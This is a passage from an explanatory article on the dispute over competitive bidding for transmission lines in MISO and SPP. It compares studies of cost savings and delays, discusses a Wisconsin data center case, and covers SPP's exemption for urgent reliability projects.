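Most of the available figures come from groups with a stake in the outcome. The Brattle Group did the best-known early study for LSP Transmission, a developer that competes for these projects. On the other side, Developers Advocating Transmission Advancements (DATA), an industry group of transmission owners, produced a paper in 2023. WIRES, another industry group, published a 2019 report by the consulting firm Concentric Energy Advisors. The utilities cite DATA and Concentric in their petition. ETCC's figures come from OK Energy Today's *Coalition fights competitive bidding moratorium pushed by utilities* (2026) and Cicio's *FERC must take action to protect ratepayers from higher transmission costs* (2026).

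| Source | Projects | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brattle, for LSP Transmission | Competitively bid, mostly outside MISO and SPP | Savings of 20% to 30% |
| ETCC | Six competitively bid in SPP | Costs 21% lower on average |
| ETCC | Eight competitively bid in MISO | Costs 38% lower on average |
| ETCC | 19 competitively bid | Costs 34% lower on average |
| DATA | Competitively bid | Final costs 59% to 66% above winning bids |
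| Concentric, published by WIRES | Built by incumbents | Final costs from 2.9% below planners' estimates to 7% above |

At least seven of the eight savings ETCC reports for MISO must come from bids or forecasts rather than final costs, because only one competitively bid MISO project was in service by May 2026. These estimates show that developers offered to build the lines for less than expected, but that doesn't guarantee customers will pay less.

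The utilities' comparison has a different flaw. DATA measured competitive projects against their winning bids, while Concentric measured incumbents' projects against planners' estimates, which are often higher than winning bids. Suppose planners expect a line to cost $100 million and a developer wins with a bid of $66 million, 34% less. If the final cost were 59% to 66% above the bid, it would be $105 million to $110 million. An incumbent whose costs fell within Concentric's range would build the line for $97 million to $107 million. Even with that overrun, the competitive line would cost about the same as the incumbent's or slightly more.

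These averages come from different projects, so the example doesn't predict what would happen to a Missouri line. It also leaves out the cost cap. If the developer had to honor a cap of $66 million, customers would keep the whole saving and the developer would pay for the overrun. Customers would save about $83 million in depreciation and return over 40 years, at the 7% return used earlier. The utilities argue that winning developers use exceptions and price escalators to charge more than they bid. The wording of a cap can therefore matter more than the size of the bid.

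MISO's experience gives some support to the competitive developers. Its one completed competitively bid project, the Duff–Coleman line between Indiana and Kentucky, opened six months early and cost less than the developer had committed to. MISO also noted that the utilities cited no competitive MISO project with overruns like those they found elsewhere. More recent bids have often been below MISO's estimates, but one finished line is very little evidence.

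As the utilities say, no public study has shown that bidding systematically lowers final construction costs in MISO and SPP, but they haven't shown that it raises them either. Katie Jereza of the Department of Energy told Schleis that competition had made projects faster and cheaper in some parts of the country but had worked less well in others.

Whether bidding helps also depends on the type of project. MISO received only one bid for each of two projects that mainly involved putting new wires on replacement towers. It concluded that bidding was inefficient for such work and stopped requiring it. A long line on a new route gives developers more room to compete on design, financing and construction.

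### How much time does bidding take?

The utilities say bidding delays projects by an average of 16 to 20 months in MISO and SPP. MISO says its own process takes about 8 to 20 months, from its board's approval of a line to a signed agreement with the developer. Its rules allow 60 days to invite bids, 165 days for developers to submit them and 165 days to evaluate them, a total of about 13 months. Staggering the bidding for several projects can add time. MISO can also move faster than its rules require, as when it evaluated one small line in 90 days.

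Those months don't necessarily make the line late. MISO typically approves regional lines six to ten years before they are due to open, and its published schedules show no difference in timing between competitive projects and those it assigned directly. Bidding may still delay a line that opens on schedule. The utilities say an incumbent can start engineering work and talks with landowners before the board approves a line, so it might have finished early.

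A real delay would be expensive. Citing a 2025 Grid Strategies study published by WIRES, the utilities say that each year of delay loses $150 million to $370 million in benefits for every $1 billion invested, and adds about $200 million to construction costs. The total would be $350 million to $570 million, while bidding would save $340 million on a $1 billion line if it cut the cost by ETCC's average of 34%. On these figures, bidding isn't worthwhile if it delays the line by a year, but it could save a great deal if it fits within the existing schedule.

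The utilities also estimate that delayed transmission causes an annual economic loss of $394 million to $749 million for every 1,000 MW of data center demand. Their witness Michael Schnitzer calculated this as a loss of economic welfare, not an increase in electricity bills. FERC may consider that loss important, but the estimate doesn't show whether competition would save Missouri households money.

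A dispute in Wisconsin shows how hard it can be to blame a delay on bidding. In February 2025, MISO invited bids for a group of lines and substations due in June 2033, and developers submitted proposals in July. In September, a local utility requested service for a data center by the end of 2027, which would require three of the substations to open more than five years early.

MISO awarded the project to Viridon, a developer from outside the area, in January 2026. It then reassigned the three substations to the incumbent, American Transmission Company, because it judged Viridon unlikely to get Wisconsin's approvals in time. The utilities cite this as an example of harmful delay. MISO responds that the final date wasn't known until after bids were submitted, and that bidding did not delay the data center.

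This case shows that a data center can change its plans faster than MISO can choose a developer, and that an incumbent may be better placed to respond. But MISO reassigned the urgent part without canceling competition for the rest, which weakens the argument for a five-year suspension.

### Why incumbents built 98% of recent lines

The Department of Energy's Needs Study found that incumbent utilities built 98% of the 85,000 circuit-miles completed between 2016 and 2024. Other developers built about 1,700. The department counts a developer as an incumbent if it builds within the area where it distributes electricity to retail customers.

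The share is high mainly because most transmission work never goes out to bid. In MISO, only two categories of regional project are eligible, and the rules exempt upgrades to existing equipment, some urgent reliability projects, and lines covered by a state right of first refusal. Only four of MISO's 11 annual plans under these rules included competitive projects, for a total of 14. Since regional lines take years to build, few of those projects could have entered service by 2024.

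The 98% figure indicates how rare competition has been, though not exactly, because an incumbent can win a competition. It doesn't measure whether competition saves money. A fair test of that would compare the final costs of similar lines, some competitively bid and others assigned directly.

The savings from competition may be limited. If every mile cost the same, cutting costs by 34% on 2% of the work would lower the total by less than 1%. Regional lines cost more per mile than small local projects, so the real effect could be larger. It could also grow as MISO and SPP approve bigger regional plans, if they put the new lines out to bid.

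### The dispute over urgent lines in SPP

SPP may bypass bidding for many lines even if FERC rejects the petition. Its rules exempt projects needed within three years to fix a reliability problem. Cicio argues that SPP is misusing this exemption to favor incumbents. On October 28, ETCC and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America filed their own complaint against SPP with FERC.

Growing demand is a reasonable argument for using the exemption more often. SPP's latest plan indicates that peak demand could grow by 90% by 2035, according to Walton, and a line that once seemed useful in ten years may now be necessary in three. But SPP decides which lines are urgent, and its incumbent members benefit when it skips bidding. For Evergy's customers, who help pay for SPP's regional lines, the definition of "urgent" could matter as much as FERC's ruling on the nine utilities' request.
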